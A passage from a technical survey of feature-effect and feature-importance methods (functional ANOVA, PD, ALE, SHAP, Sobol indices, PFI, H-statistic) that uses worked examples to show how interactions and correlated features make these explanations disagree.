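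Il Idrissi and colleagues also prove that the conditional recursion gives the generalized decomposition only if the features are independent. They point out that hierarchical orthogonality is a choice, and that other rules for separating the terms would give other decompositions.

### Computing the terms

We can compute each term directly from a few averages if the features are independent. Correlation makes the terms depend on one another, so we have to solve for them together. In June 2026, *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images* still called this computation "a difficult and open problem".

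Lengerich and colleagues had already developed an exact algorithm for models whose predictions are constant within regions, such as tree ensembles. When they applied it to additive models with interactions, some of the resulting effects contradicted the originally fitted ones, although the predictions were the same. Their algorithm needs the data distribution, whereas the newer TreeHFD estimates the decomposition from a sample.

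*Exact Functional ANOVA Decomposition for Categorical Inputs Models* (Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues, March 2026) gives an explicit solution for any type of model with categorical features. The main idea is to divide by probabilities. For a group of binary features, the method takes +1 if an even number of them equal 1 and −1 if an odd number do, then divides by the probability of the observed combination. Averaging over the data cancels the probabilities, leaving plus and minus signs that add up to zero, as hierarchical orthogonality requires.

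In the small example, this gives 8/5 at (0, 0), 8 at (1, 1) and −8 at the other two points. Multiplying by 5/128 gives the interaction found above. Features with more categories need more such functions, and a system of linear equations determines how much of each to use.

The system has one unknown for every combination of feature values, so an exact solution is practical up to about 10,000 combinations. Solving it took 0.5 seconds on a car evaluation dataset with 1,728 combinations and 54 seconds on a nursery school dataset with 12,960. The results closely matched estimated SHAP values, as expected, because the features in both datasets are independent. This agreement supports the calculation, but neither run tested how it handles correlated features.

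Most real datasets contain only a tiny fraction of the possible combinations, and the solution is then no longer unique. Ferrere and colleagues go through the functions from main effects upwards and keep each one that the functions already chosen can't reproduce. How well a short list works depends on the model:

| Model's task | Functions used | Variance of predictions explained | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
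| Mushrooms | 86 | almost 100% | 0.3 seconds |
| Connect-4, main effects | 83 | 45% | 10 seconds |
| Poker hands, main effects | 76 | 0.3% | 1.8 seconds |
| Handwritten digits, main effects | 674 | 54% | 10 seconds |
| Handwritten digits, with interactions | 10,000 | 86% | 15 minutes |

The poker result makes sense because one card reveals very little about the type of hand.

The order of the search can also determine which feature is assigned an effect. In one test, X₃ was always equal to X₂ and the model used both, with opposite signs. The algorithm considered X₂ first, so it assigned no effect to X₃. If it had considered X₃ first, it would have assigned none to X₂. This could easily mislead someone auditing which inputs a model uses.

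### The general theory for continuous features

In May 2026, Ferrere and colleagues extended the method to continuous features. They assume that each feature lies between −1 and 1 and that the joint density stays between two positive constants. They replace the plus and minus signs with Legendre polynomials, a standard family of curves that average zero over this interval, and divide by the density of the features in the group. They prove that every function with finite variance has exactly one expansion in these building blocks, and that small changes in the function cause only small changes in the coefficients. Finding the decomposition is then a regression problem with infinitely many coefficients.

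Their estimator keeps only main effects and sometimes pairwise interactions, using polynomials of degree 10 or lower. It estimates the densities from the data and fits the coefficients by least squares. They tested it on six datasets with 8 to 81 features and up to four kinds of model. It reproduced at least 85 percent of the variance in the predictions in every case and took no more than about 11 seconds on a laptop. The remaining correlations between sizeable interactions and their own main effects were below 0.1.

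These results are promising, but they measure fit on the same data used to estimate the terms. For the diabetes dataset, most fits started from 741 candidate functions for only 768 observations, although a selection step then removed many of the functions. In a simulation with known main effects, SHAP and several other methods also came close to the correct curves, but the correlation between features was only 1/6, so the simulation provides little evidence about performance under strong correlation. Ferrere and colleagues leave open how fast the estimator's error falls as the sample grows.

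### A constraint that gives partial dependence and SHAP

Hiabu and colleagues choose a different constraint, which leads to the marginal decomposition. For every group S, the terms that contain at least one feature from S must add up to zero on average when we draw the features in S without regard to the others:

sum over all T that share a feature with S of [average of g_T over the features in S] = 0.

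The individual terms don't have to average to zero. In the small example, the main effect of x₁ averages −1/16 over x₁ and the interaction averages 1/16 over x₁ at either value of x₂, so the two averages sum to zero.

Exactly one decomposition satisfies this constraint, whatever the correlations between features. Its terms are those of the standard recursion with marginal averages, so the same terms produce both the PD curves and the marginal SHAP values.

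The calculation is manageable for models built from small pieces. If one tree uses features 1 and 2 and another uses features 3, 4 and 5, handling the trees separately takes 10 averages instead of 31. Hiabu and colleagues provide software that does this for boosted trees and a related method called random planted forest.

The marginal terms are also useful for removing a protected feature such as gender. Dropping every term that contains gender gives the same result as averaging the predictions over the distribution of gender. If gender may influence the other features but they don't influence gender, Hiabu and colleagues show that this removes both its direct and indirect effects on the prediction. Dropping terms from the generalized decomposition doesn't do this. In the small example, it would leave x₂ with an effect of 3/8 instead of the required 1/4.

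### What a unique pure effect settles

Each of these constraints can define a unique pure effect, but the effects differ. For F = x₁x₂ with correlated normal features, the PD curve, the ALE curve and the M-plot already differ from one another, and the generalized decomposition adds a fourth result. With a correlation of 0.5, its main effect is 0.4(x₁² − 1), which lies between the ALE curve and the centred M-plot. The same choice arises in *Common Functional Decompositions Can Mis-attribute Differences in Outcomes Between Populations* (2025), which concerns attributing a difference in average outcomes between two groups of people to individual features. This requires a decomposition, and both functional ANOVA and ALE are widely used.

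The generalized decomposition is a good choice for measuring how much of the variation in a model's predictions only interactions can explain. It assigns no interactions to an additive model, even when the features are correlated, and it gives most weight to combinations of feature values that actually occur. The marginal decomposition is better for measuring how predictions change when we change one input and leave the others alone.

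Neither choice makes pure, partial and full effects agree. These are the effects of x₁ in the small binary example:

| Decomposition | Pure at (1, 1) | Partial | Full | Pure at (1, 0) | Partial | Full |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0.125 | 0.438 | 0.750 | 0.125 | 0.063 | 0 |
| Generalized | 0.281 | 0.438 | 0.594 | 0.281 | 0.125 | −0.031 |
| Conditional | 0.375 | 0.438 | 0.500 | 0.375 | 0.188 | 0 |

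The partial effects at (1, 1) are equal across the rows only because the two features play identical roles there and must split the same total. At (1, 0), the partial effects differ by a factor of three.

The generalized full effect of x₁ is −0.031 at (1, 0), even though the prediction is 0 for any value of x₁ when x₂ = 0. The effect is also −0.031 at (0, 0), so the difference between the two points is correctly zero. The effect at a single point does not measure how the prediction would change if we altered x₁.

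## Why importance rankings change with the treatment of interactions

People often want to rank features by a single number that measures how much the whole model relies on each one. These importance scores also come in pure, partial and full versions, and the choice of version can move a feature from the bottom of the ranking to the top.

Averaging a feature's effects across individual predictions doesn't measure its importance, because positive and negative effects cancel. Zhu and Apley (2025), in *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects*, point out that the average SHAP values of all features add up to zero. One solution is to average the squares or absolute values instead. Another is to define a payoff for the whole model and apply the usual formulas for pure, partial and full effects to it.

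### Scores based on variance and scores based on loss

Fumagalli and colleagues define two payoffs of this kind. If F_S is the prediction when only the features in S are known, they are

variance payoff: v(S) = variance of F_S over the data

loss payoff: v(S) = −(average loss of F_S compared with the true outcomes).

The variance payoff measures how much the predictions vary, and the loss payoff measures how accurate they are. Most of the common importance scores are pure, partial or full effects for one of these payoffs.

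| Kind of effect | Based on variance | Based on loss |
|---|---|---|
| Pure | variance of the PD curve, first-order Sobol index | reduction in loss when only this feature is known |
| Partial | Shapley effects | SAGE |
| Full | total Sobol index | permutation feature importance (PFI), conditional feature importance (CFI) |

The Sobol indices are the pure and full scores divided by the total variance of the predictions. Shapley effects are the Shapley values of the variance payoff, and SAGE values are the Shapley values of the loss payoff. In theory SAGE uses conditional perturbation, but in practice people compute it with marginal perturbation.

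PFI is the increase in loss after a marginal perturbation, in which we shuffle one feature's values across all observations. CFI is a conditional score because it shuffles the feature only among observations with similar values for the features correlated with it.

Laberge and colleagues use a version of PFI that doesn't need the true outcomes. They average the prediction over the values of one feature and take the mean squared difference from the original prediction. If the features are independent, the result equals the total Sobol index before division by the variance. Ordinary shuffling with squared loss gives twice this value if the model's errors are pure noise, because the random replacement values add variation. The doubling applies to every feature, so it doesn't affect the ranking.

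### A feature that switches between two others

Laberge and colleagues illustrate the problem with a model that returns x₀ if x₁ is at least 0 and x₂ otherwise. The features are independent and uniform between −1 and 1. Let s be 1/2 when x₁ is at least 0 and −1/2 when it is negative. Then

F = x₀/2 + x₂/2 + s·x₀ − s·x₂.

The first two terms are the main effects of x₀ and x₂, and the other two are their interactions with x₁. Each feature has variance 1/3 and s² is always 1/4, so all four terms have variance 1/12. The total variance is 1/3.

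The pure score of x₀ counts only its main effect and equals 1/12. Its full score also counts the whole interaction and equals 1/6. Its SHAP value is x₀/2 + s·x₀/2, which has a mean square of 1/12 + 1/48 = 5/48. The SHAP value of x₁ is the sum of half of each interaction, which has a mean square of 1/48 + 1/48 = 1/24.

| Score | x₀ | x₁ | x₂ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance of the PD curve (pure) | 1/12 | 0 | 1/12 | 1/6 |
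| Mean squared SHAP value (partial) | 5/48 | 1/24 | 5/48 | 1/4 |
| Shapley effect (partial) | 1/8 | 1/12 | 1/8 | 1/3 |
| PFI, as mean squared change in prediction (full) | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/2 |

So x₁ is irrelevant by the first score and tied for most important by the last. If we know only x₁, our best guess of the prediction is always 0. But if we know x₀ and x₂, we still need x₁ to know which of them the model returns.

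Suppose a slightly larger model returned x₀ + x₃ if x₁ is at least 0 and x₂ + x₄ otherwise. Then x₁ alone would rank first by PFI, with 1/3, twice the value of any other feature. Its PD-based score would still be 0, and it would still rank last by mean squared SHAP value, with 1/12 compared with 5/48 for each of the others.

The two partial scores differ in when they divide an interaction among its k features. Mean squared SHAP values divide it before squaring, so each feature gets 1/k² of the interaction's variance. Shapley effects divide the variance itself, so each feature gets 1/k. The SHAP library averages absolute values instead of squares, which gives 1/4, 1/6 and 1/4 in this example and leaves the ranking unchanged.

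### Why full scores add up to too much

The predictions in this example have a variance of 1/3, but the PFI scores add up to 1/2. Like full effects on single predictions, PFI counts each interaction once for every feature involved, which here means twice.

We therefore can't read full scores as percentages, because the total Sobol index is 1/2 for each of the three features, which adds up to 150 percent. We also can't add two full scores to find the effect of losing both features. The PFI scores of x₀ and x₁ add up to 1/3, but their joint score is 1/4 because it includes the interaction between them only once.

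### Median income and working days

Fumagalli and colleagues found a similar change when they used variance-based scores with marginal perturbation to explain a boosted-tree model of California house prices. Median income had almost no pure effect but a large full effect, mainly because of its interactions with latitude and longitude.

Part of this gap between pure and full scores may come from correlation between features. The analysis also found a negative pure interaction score for latitude and longitude. If the features were independent, this score would be a variance and couldn't be negative. When features are correlated, the scores also include covariances between the terms of the decomposition, so we can't attribute the whole gap to interactions in the model.

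Laberge and colleagues trained a random forest to predict hourly bike rentals and computed three importance scores for each feature. The working-day feature ranked second by PFI and fourth by SHAP, but had no importance by partial dependence. A working day raises predictions at rush hour and lowers them in the afternoon, and these effects largely cancel in the partial dependence average.

Other models trained on the same data behave similarly. In *GRANITE*, Herbinger and colleagues found that the working-day feature contributed to a boosted-tree model only through interactions. Zhu and Apley trained a neural network to predict the logarithm of hourly rentals. Their results for the four most important features are below. The scores are square roots, and the pure score is the standard deviation of the ALE curve.

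| Feature | ALE main effect (pure) | SHAP (partial) | PFI (full) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hour | 1.233 | 1.269 | 1.870 |
| Working day | 0.090 | 0.240 | 0.671 |
| Perceived temperature | 0.262 | 0.245 | 0.401 |
| Quarter | 0.261 | 0.281 | 0.419 |

The working-day feature is again second by PFI and fourth by SHAP. To check whether interactions explain this, we square its PFI score and halve the result to undo the doubling from shuffling, which gives 0.225. Its squared SHAP score is 0.058, about a quarter of that, as we would expect from a feature that acts almost entirely through interactions with one other feature at a time. For the hour, the ratio is 0.92, because most of its importance comes from its main effect. The check is only approximate because the features are correlated.

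The hour ranks first in all three columns, so interactions don't necessarily change the top of a ranking. Interactions matter most for features with small main effects. In a loss-based analysis of the bike data, Fumagalli and colleagues also found that the working-day feature was more important under the full score than under the pure score, but most other differences were minor.

### How loss-based scores can change the ranking again

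If the features are independent and the model's errors are pure noise, variance-based and loss-based scores give the same ranking under squared loss. Correlation can change this even in a model without interactions. Zhu and Apley compare scores on a linear model with three standard normal features, two of them correlated. Suppose the model is

F = x₁ + x₂ + 0.5x₃,

the correlation between x₁ and x₂ is −0.9, and the outcome is F plus noise. The scores are as follows, with PFI and CFI halved to undo the doubling from shuffling.

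| Score | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance of the PD curve | 1 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Pure score based on loss, marginal | −0.8 | −0.8 | 0.25 |
| SAGE | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.25 |
| PFI | 1 | 1 | 0.25 |
| CFI | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.25 |

The negative scores mean that predictions based on x₁ alone are less accurate than always predicting the average. If x₁ is 2, the PD curve predicts 2, but x₂ is probably close to −2 and cancels most of this. The predictions improve only when we know both features. The total improvement is 0.2, and SAGE gives half of it to each feature. CFI is low for x₁ and x₂ because either one can largely be inferred from the other.

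Zhu and Apley therefore object to requiring importance scores to add up to the variance of the predictions. The variance is small here because x₁ and x₂ usually cancel, but the model responds strongly to both. If the correlation weakened, either feature could change the predictions a lot. Zhu and Apley reject CFI for similar reasons, whereas Hooker, Mentch and Zhou prefer conditional scores because these scores avoid extrapolation.

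Negative scores also occur in practice. Fumagalli and colleagues trained a neural network on the California data and found negative pure loss-based scores for both latitude and longitude, but a strong positive interaction between them, because the model needs both coordinates to locate a house. They advise caution with pure loss-based scores for complex models unless the perturbation is conditional.

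The rankings can also differ because the model is wrong. Suppose it predicts x₁ + x₂, with independent standard normal features, but the true outcome is x₁ plus noise. The variance-based scores are equal, since the model relies equally on both features. With squared loss, however, PFI is 2 for x₁ and 0 for x₂, because x₂ is unrelated to the outcome and shuffling it doesn't change the expected loss. Since variance-based scores measure how much the model uses a feature and loss-based scores measure how much the feature helps it predict, comparing them can reveal features that the model has overfitted.

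### An importance score based on ALE

Zhu and Apley propose a pure score and a full score that avoid extrapolation. The pure score is the variance of the ALE curve. For the full score, they start from each observation's change in prediction across its interval, as for an ALE curve, but they don't average these changes:

1. Join one change from each interval into a curve, and repeat until there are about as many curves as observations per interval.
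2. Shift the curves so that they are all zero at one chosen value of the feature.
3. Take the variance over all the curves and all the feature's values in the data.

If the feature has no interactions, the curves are identical and the full score equals the pure score. Otherwise the curves differ and the full score is higher. The full score includes interactions of every order without requiring them to be computed separately.

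The result depends on how we join the changes. The simplest way joins the largest change from each interval, then the second largest, and so on, but this also accumulates noise. In a random forest, it gave a feature with no real effect a score of 0.213. Zhu and Apley's preferred method uses a tree to join changes from observations with similar values of the other features, and reduced the score to 0.041.

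The scores were tested on 10,000 simulated observations in which x₁ and x₂ interacted and should have tied for first place, ahead of x₃. The correlation between x₂ and x₃ was 0.9. All scores gave the right order for a neural network. For a random forest with similar accuracy, PFI ranked x₃ above x₂, and SHAP ranked x₃ first, probably because the forest extrapolated poorly to unusual combinations of x₂ and x₃. The ALE-based score was still close to correct for the forest, at 1.69 for x₁, 1.65 for x₂ and 1.24 for x₃. It took up to about three seconds per feature, compared with 12 to 40 minutes for SHAP.

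The new full score doesn't always equal the total Sobol index, even before that index is divided by the variance. In the switching model, the score is 1/6 for x₀ and x₂ but 1/3 for x₁, so x₁ alone now ranks first. Each curve for x₁ jumps by x₀ − x₂ at x₁ = 0. Because the curve must be zero at the chosen value, the whole jump appears on one side. Centring each curve on its mean would put half the jump on each side and reduce the variance to 1/6.

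In the bike data, the working-day feature has an ALE-based full score of 0.56 and a PFI score of 0.47 without the doubling. The ALE-based score may be higher because this feature also has only two values. But it can be much higher for features with many values too. For the hour, the ALE-based score is 1.98 and the PFI score is 1.32.

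## Measuring how far explanations disagree

The bike rental scores show that pure and full effects can rank a feature differently, but not how large the disagreement is for the model as a whole or whether another model would have less of it. Several measures quantify the disagreement, some by comparing two explanations directly and others by measuring the interactions that cause it.

A smaller version of the running model is enough to compare them:

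f = 3X₁X₂ + X₃.

The features are independent. X₁ has a standard normal distribution, and X₂ and X₃ are each −1 or 1 with equal probability. The interaction has variance 9 and the main effect of X₃ has variance 1, so the predictions have variance 10.

### The squared distance between two explanations

The most direct measure takes two explanations of the same predictions, subtracts one from the other for every feature, squares the differences, adds them up and averages over the data:

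D = average over observations of the sum over features i of [φᵢ(x) − φ′ᵢ(x)]².

Laberge and colleagues use this distance to compare partial dependence, SHAP and a local version of PFI, which are respectively pure, partial and full effects with marginal perturbation. In *GRANITE*, Herbinger and colleagues also allow other functions of the difference, such as its absolute value. The distance is zero if the explanations agree everywhere, and it has no upper limit.

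| Effect | X₁ | X₂ | X₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure | 0 | 0 | x₃ |
| Partial | 1.5x₁x₂ | 1.5x₁x₂ | x₃ |
| Full | 3x₁x₂ | 3x₁x₂ | x₃ |

Since (x₁x₂)² averages 1, the distance between the full and pure effects is 9 + 9 = 18. The partial effects are at a distance of 2.25 + 2.25 = 4.5 from both the full and the pure effects. X₃ adds nothing to any of these distances.

The distances depend on the scale of the output. If a model predicted prices in dollars instead of thousands of dollars, the distances would all be a million times larger. Dividing them by the variance of the predictions removes this dependence and gives 1.8, 0.45 and 0.45 here.

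Laberge and colleagues also define the distance between two sets of global importance scores as the sum of the squared differences between the scores. The scores are in squared units of the prediction, so this distance is in fourth powers of those units. Doubling the predictions would therefore multiply the global distance by 16, but the local distance by only 4. In our example, the variance of the PD curve differs from PFI by 9 for both X₁ and X₂, so the global distance between them is 81 + 81 = 162.

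### How much each interaction counts

An interaction among k features has weight 1 in the full–pure gap, 1/k in the partial–pure gap and (k − 1)/k in the full–partial gap.

If the features are independent, the interaction terms are uncorrelated. When we square the gap and average it, the products of different interactions therefore vanish, and each interaction contributes its variance s times its squared weight. It does so once for each of its k features:

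full–pure: k × 1² × s = ks

partial–pure: k × (1/k)² × s = s/k

full–partial: k × ((k − 1)/k)² × s = (k − 1)²s/k.

Giles Hooker proposed another measure in 2004, the cost of exclusion, which is the mean squared error from leaving out all interactions:

cost = average of [F(x) − g₀ − sum of all main effects gᵢ(xᵢ)]².

With independent features, this is the sum of the interaction variances, so each interaction counts once, whatever its order. In the example, the sum is 9.

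| Features in the interaction | Full–pure | Partial–pure | Full–partial | Cost of exclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2s | 0.5s | 0.5s | s |
| 3 | 3s | 0.33s | 1.33s | s |
| 5 | 5s | 0.2s | 3.2s | s |
| 10 | 10s | 0.1s | 8.1s | s |
| Maximum, as a multiple of the total variance | d | 1/2 | (d − 1)²/d | 1 |

A small distance between partial dependence and SHAP is therefore weak evidence that a model is nearly additive. If a model consisted of a single interaction among ten features, this distance would be only a tenth of the predictions' variance, even though main effects would explain none of that variance.

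The choice of distance can also change which of two models seems to have more disagreement. Suppose model A has one interaction of variance 1 between two features, and model B has one interaction of variance 2 among five features. The partial–pure distance is 0.5 for A and 0.4 for B, but the full–pure distance is 2 for A and 10 for B.

Dividing the full–pure distance by the cost of exclusion gives the average number of features per interaction, weighted by variance. In the example, this is 18/9 = 2. If the ratio were much larger, plots of feature pairs would probably miss most of what the model does.

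### Lack of additivity

Laberge and colleagues give a general definition that covers all of these measures. A measure of lack of additivity is a non-negative number that meets three requirements:

- It is zero if the model is additive on a box-shaped region that contains all the data. The region has to be a box because marginal perturbation recombines feature values from different observations.
- If the features are independent, it is a weighted sum of the interaction variances, with no negative weights.
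- If a feature interacts with nothing and is independent of the other features, changing its distribution does not change the measure.

They prove that a measure qualifies if it has the form

L = average of the sum over all pairs of interactions S and T of a(S, T) × g_S(x) × g_T(x),

where the a(S, T) are fixed numbers and the terms g come from the decomposition with marginal averages. The sum contains no main effects, so an additive model gives zero. Independence removes the products of different interactions and leaves the variances. The third requirement holds because a feature that interacts with nothing appears in none of the terms.

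The cost of exclusion and the squared distances between local PD, SHAP and PFI explanations therefore all measure lack of additivity. For the cost of exclusion, every a(S, T) is 1. For a squared distance, squaring the gap for feature i gives a product for every pair of interactions S and T that both contain i. Summing over the features makes a(S, T) the product of the weights of S and T times the number of features they share.

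Full, partial and pure effects can disagree only if the model has interactions. When the features are independent, any interaction always makes these effects disagree, because every interaction has a positive weight in all three distances.

### The link to Sobol indices

In *GRANITE*, Herbinger and colleagues prove that if the features are independent, the full–pure distance can be calculated from variances alone:

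full–pure distance = sum over features of (total Sobol variance − first-order Sobol variance).

These are the total and first-order Sobol indices before division by the variance of the predictions. The proof takes three steps:

1. The total Sobol variance of feature i is the variance of the predictions minus the variance that remains when i is unknown. With independent features, the variances of the terms add up, so the difference is the summed variance of all terms that contain i.
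2. The first-order variance is the variance of i's main effect. Subtracting it leaves the summed variance of all interactions that contain i.
3. Adding up over the features counts an interaction among k features k times. This gives the sum of ks over all interactions, which is the full–pure distance.

In the example, the total variances are 9, 9 and 1, and the first-order variances are 0, 0 and 1. The differences add up to 18. Someone who already has the Sobol indices can therefore compute the distance without explaining any predictions.

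There is no such shortcut for partial effects. The Shapley effects in the example are 4.5, 4.5 and 1, and subtracting the first-order variances leaves a total of 9, twice the partial–pure distance of 4.5. The two differ because Shapley effects give each of the k features in an interaction 1/k of the interaction's variance, while squared SHAP values give each only 1/k².

### The spread of ICE curves

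The measures so far describe the whole model. To find out which features cause the disagreement, we can measure how much the ICE curves of each feature differ in shape:

heterogeneity of feature j = average over v of the variance of the mean-centred ICE curves at v.

In the example, the centred curves for X₁ are 3x₂v. Their variance at each v is 9v², which averages 9 over v, so the heterogeneity of X₁ is 9. The heterogeneity of X₂ is also 9, and that of X₃ is 0. When features are independent, a feature's heterogeneity equals its total Sobol variance minus its first-order Sobol variance, so it is the feature's share of the full–pure distance.

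Published versions of this measure use different units. In *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions*, Herbinger and colleagues sum the squared deviations over observations and grid points instead of averaging them. With 500 observations and 20 values of v drawn from the data, X₁ would score about 90,000. These sums are comparable only if the numbers of observations and grid points are the same.

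*Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) averages and then takes the square root, which gives 3 for X₁. This is the typical difference between an individual effect and the average effect, in the units of the prediction. The paper also proves, under certain assumptions, that a model made of single-feature curves approximates the original with a squared error of at most d times the summed squared heterogeneities. That bound is loose. With independent features and no division into regions, the error comes only from excluding interactions and is at most half the sum, because every interaction appears in the heterogeneity of at least two features. In the example, the bound is 3 × 18 = 54 and the error is 9.

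A similar-looking measure can miss interactions entirely. Palar, Saves and colleagues (2025), in *Global Sensitivity Analysis for Engineering Design Based on Individual Conditional Expectations*, calculate the standard deviation of each ICE curve along its length. They use the mean of these standard deviations as an importance score and their variance as a sign of interactions.

| Feature | Mean standard deviation | Variance of the standard deviations | Heterogeneity |
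|---|---|---|---|
| X₁ | 3 | 0 | 9 |
| X₂ | 2.39 | 3.27 | 9 |
| X₃ | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Half the curves for X₁ rise and half fall, but all are equally steep, so they all have the same standard deviation. X₁ therefore gets the same interaction score as X₃, which has no interactions.

Palar and colleagues also propose correlating each ICE curve with the PD curve, which would distinguish rising curves from falling ones. But if the PD curve is flat, as it is for X₁, the correlation is undefined. Palar and colleagues don't interpret the correlation when the PD curve's standard deviation is less than 0.5 percent of the mean standard deviation of the ICE curves, and recommend looking at the ICE curves instead.

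The paper's mean score works better. It is never below the standard deviation of the PD curve, so opposite effects cannot cancel. The paper proves this bound for several classes of functions, but it holds for any function with independent features, because the standard deviation of an average of curves cannot exceed the average of their standard deviations.

### The H-statistic

The best-known measure of interaction strength is the H-statistic, which Friedman and Popescu introduced in *Predictive learning via rule ensembles*. If feature j interacts with nothing, the model is the sum of j's PD curve and the PD function of all the other features together. The H-statistic measures how far this fails. With every function centred to average zero,

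Hⱼ² = sum of [F(x) − PDⱼ(xⱼ) − PD₋ⱼ(other features)]² / sum of F(x)²,

where both sums run over the observations. With independent features, the numerator contains exactly the interactions that involve j, so Hⱼ² is the total minus the first-order Sobol variance, divided by the variance of the predictions. In the example, H₁² = 9/10 = 0.9.

The division makes the H-statistic independent of the output's units, but its value is still affected by features that have nothing to do with the interaction. If the main effect of X₃ had a variance of 9 instead of 1, H₁² would fall from 0.9 to 0.5, although every gap between the explanations of X₁ would stay the same. The H-statistic therefore does not meet the third requirement for a measure of lack of additivity.

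A second version tests a pair of features:

Hⱼₖ² = sum of [PDⱼₖ(xⱼ, xₖ) − PDⱼ(xⱼ) − PDₖ(xₖ)]² / sum of PDⱼₖ(xⱼ, xₖ)².

The denominator now contains only the pair's joint effect. For X₁ and X₂ the result is 1, because their joint effect is pure interaction. It would still be 1 if the coefficient were 0.03 instead of 3, even though the interaction would then account for less than 0.1 percent of the variance.

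This can produce strange rankings. *A Simple and Effective Model-Based Variable Importance Measure* (2018) tested the statistic on a boosted-tree model trained on simulated data in which x₁ and x₂ interact. The pairs (x₈, x₉) and (x₇, x₁₀) had the highest values, although none of these four features affected the outcome. A likely reason is that the joint effect of two irrelevant features is close to zero, so a small amount of noise can make up most of it.

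Friedman and Popescu note that the pairwise statistic shows whether an interaction is present, but not whether it matters much to the predictions. To measure that, they suggest dividing by the variance of the whole model instead. With a coefficient of 0.03, the pairwise value would then be 0.0009.

There is no agreed threshold for a large H-statistic. *Supervised Machine Learning Techniques* (2020) notes that the statistic's distribution is unknown and recommends checking high values against a joint partial dependence plot of the two features. *Interpretable Machine Learning for Survival Analysis* (2024) adds that people often compute the statistic on a subsample to save time, which can make it unstable.

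The two works also disagree about the range. The first gives it as 0 to 1, while the second warns that the statistic can exceed 1. Both can be right, depending on whether the features are correlated. Take F = (x₁ − x₂)², where both features are standard normal with correlation ρ. The centred PD curves are x₁² − 1 and x₂² − 1, so the numerator is the variance of −2x₁x₂, and

H² = 4(1 + ρ²) / [8(1 − ρ)²].

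This is 0.5 when the features are independent, 2.5 when their correlation is 0.5 and 90.5 when it is 0.9. As the correlation rises, x₁ and x₂ become nearly equal and the predictions barely vary, but the PD curves still describe what would happen if the two features were far apart.

Friedman and Popescu compare H with the values it takes for models trained on artificial data that have main effects but no interactions, rather than with a fixed threshold. Goldstein and colleagues later used the same kind of data for their visual test of ICE plots.

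Friedman and Popescu tested the H statistic on 5,000 simulated observations with 100 features, of which only eight affected the outcome. Features 1, 2 and 3 interacted jointly, and features 4 and 5 interacted with each other. After they subtracted the average H across ten artificial datasets, the first five features stood out, and features 6 to 10 showed no evidence of interactions. The pairwise statistic showed that feature 1 interacted with features 2 and 3. A version for triples confirmed that the three interacted jointly and not just in pairs.

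### Rank and top-k scores

Many users care only about how the features rank. The top-k agreement score is the share of the k highest-ranked features in one explanation that are also among the k highest in the other. (This k is unrelated to the number of features in an interaction.) The score ranges from 0 to 1, but the two lists overlap heavily by chance when k is close to the number of features. With three features, any two top-2 lists share at least one, so the score can't fall below 1/2.

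Spearman's rank correlation uses the whole ranking. With d features and no ties, it is

1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) / [d(d² − 1)],

which ranges from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones. Neither score changes when we rescale the output.

Laberge and colleagues left rank-based scores out of their analysis because theoretical guarantees for ranks are extremely difficult to obtain. The example shows the difficulty if the coefficient 3 is replaced with b. The PFI scores are then b², b² and 1, and the PD-based scores are 0, 0 and 1. At b = 0.99, both methods rank X₃ first, so the top-1 score is 1. At b = 1.01, PFI no longer ranks X₃ first, and the score drops to 0. The full–pure distance, 2b², rises only from 1.96 to 2.04. A rank score stays constant until two features swap places and then jumps, so no weighted sum of interaction variances can reproduce it.

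Laberge and colleagues cite one experiment in which correlations between explanations were related to additivity. Schwarzschild and colleagues trained neural networks with a penalty for low correlation between the explanations from different methods. The networks tended to become more linear in their inputs, and linear models are additive.

### What goes wrong when features are correlated

The Sobol identity fails when features are correlated, and either side can be larger than the other. The table compares the identity's two sides for standard normal features, using variance payoffs to compute the Sobol differences.

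| Model | Correlation | Perturbation | Full–pure distance | Total minus first-order, summed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁x₂ | 0 | either | 2 | 2 |
| x₁x₂ | 0.5 | marginal | 4.5 | 2.5 |
| x₁ + x₂ | 0.5 | marginal | 0 | 2 |
| x₁ + x₂ | 0.5 | conditional | 1.5 | −3 |

In the third row, the model is additive and the explanations agree perfectly, but the Sobol difference is 2 because it includes the covariance between x₁ and x₂. In the last row, the Sobol difference is negative, which is impossible for a squared distance. The distance in that row is 1.5 because conditional perturbation creates an interaction that the model doesn't have.

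The cost of exclusion can also mislead, and it means little unless the decomposition used to compute it is reported too. For x₁x₂ with a correlation of 0.5, the predictions have a variance of 1.25, but the cost of exclusion based on marginal averages is 2.25. Keeping only the constant and main effects is therefore worse than always predicting the average. The generalized decomposition chooses the main effects that fit the data best, and its cost of exclusion for the same model is only 0.45.

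When features are correlated, all the measures based on PD or ICE curves evaluate the model at unrealistic combinations of their values. A measure may therefore be large only because of predictions far from any observation.

Correlation between features can also lead a model to learn spurious interactions during training. Friedman and Popescu point out that if the true outcome is a curved function of one feature, a model can approximate the curve with an interaction between that feature and another strongly correlated with it. Even a very accurate model can have such interactions. For tree ensembles, they suggest favouring repeated splits on the same feature within a branch, as strongly as possible without reducing accuracy.

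### Separating real gaps from estimation error

In practice we estimate every curve from a finite sample, so part of any gap may be noise. In March 2026, Heiß and colleagues split the expected squared error of a PD or ALE curve, compared with the same curve for the true function, into four parts:

- Model bias is the average error of the trained models.
- Estimation bias comes from the way the curve is computed, for example from the width of ALE's intervals.
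- Model variance is the variation between models trained on different samples.
- Estimation variance is the variation between curves computed for one model from different samples.

Only the last two are noise in the usual sense, and only estimation variance concerns the explanation of a fixed model. A centred PD curve has none of this sampling noise if its feature has no interactions, as with X₃ in the example. For X₁, the centred ICE curves have a variance of 36 at v = 2, so the PD curve estimated from 100 observations has a standard error of 0.6 at that point. Its true height is zero, but the estimate could easily show a visible slope.

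The disagreement itself is easier to estimate. With 100 observations, the sample variance of the centred ICE curves for X₁ is on average only 1 percent too low. Sampling noise can tilt a flat PD curve, but it will hardly hide that the individual curves go in opposite directions.

If a feature has no interactions, its ALE curve has no estimation variance either, as long as every interval contains an observation. For features that interact, the variance depends on the number of observations per interval, so ALE needs more data than PD.

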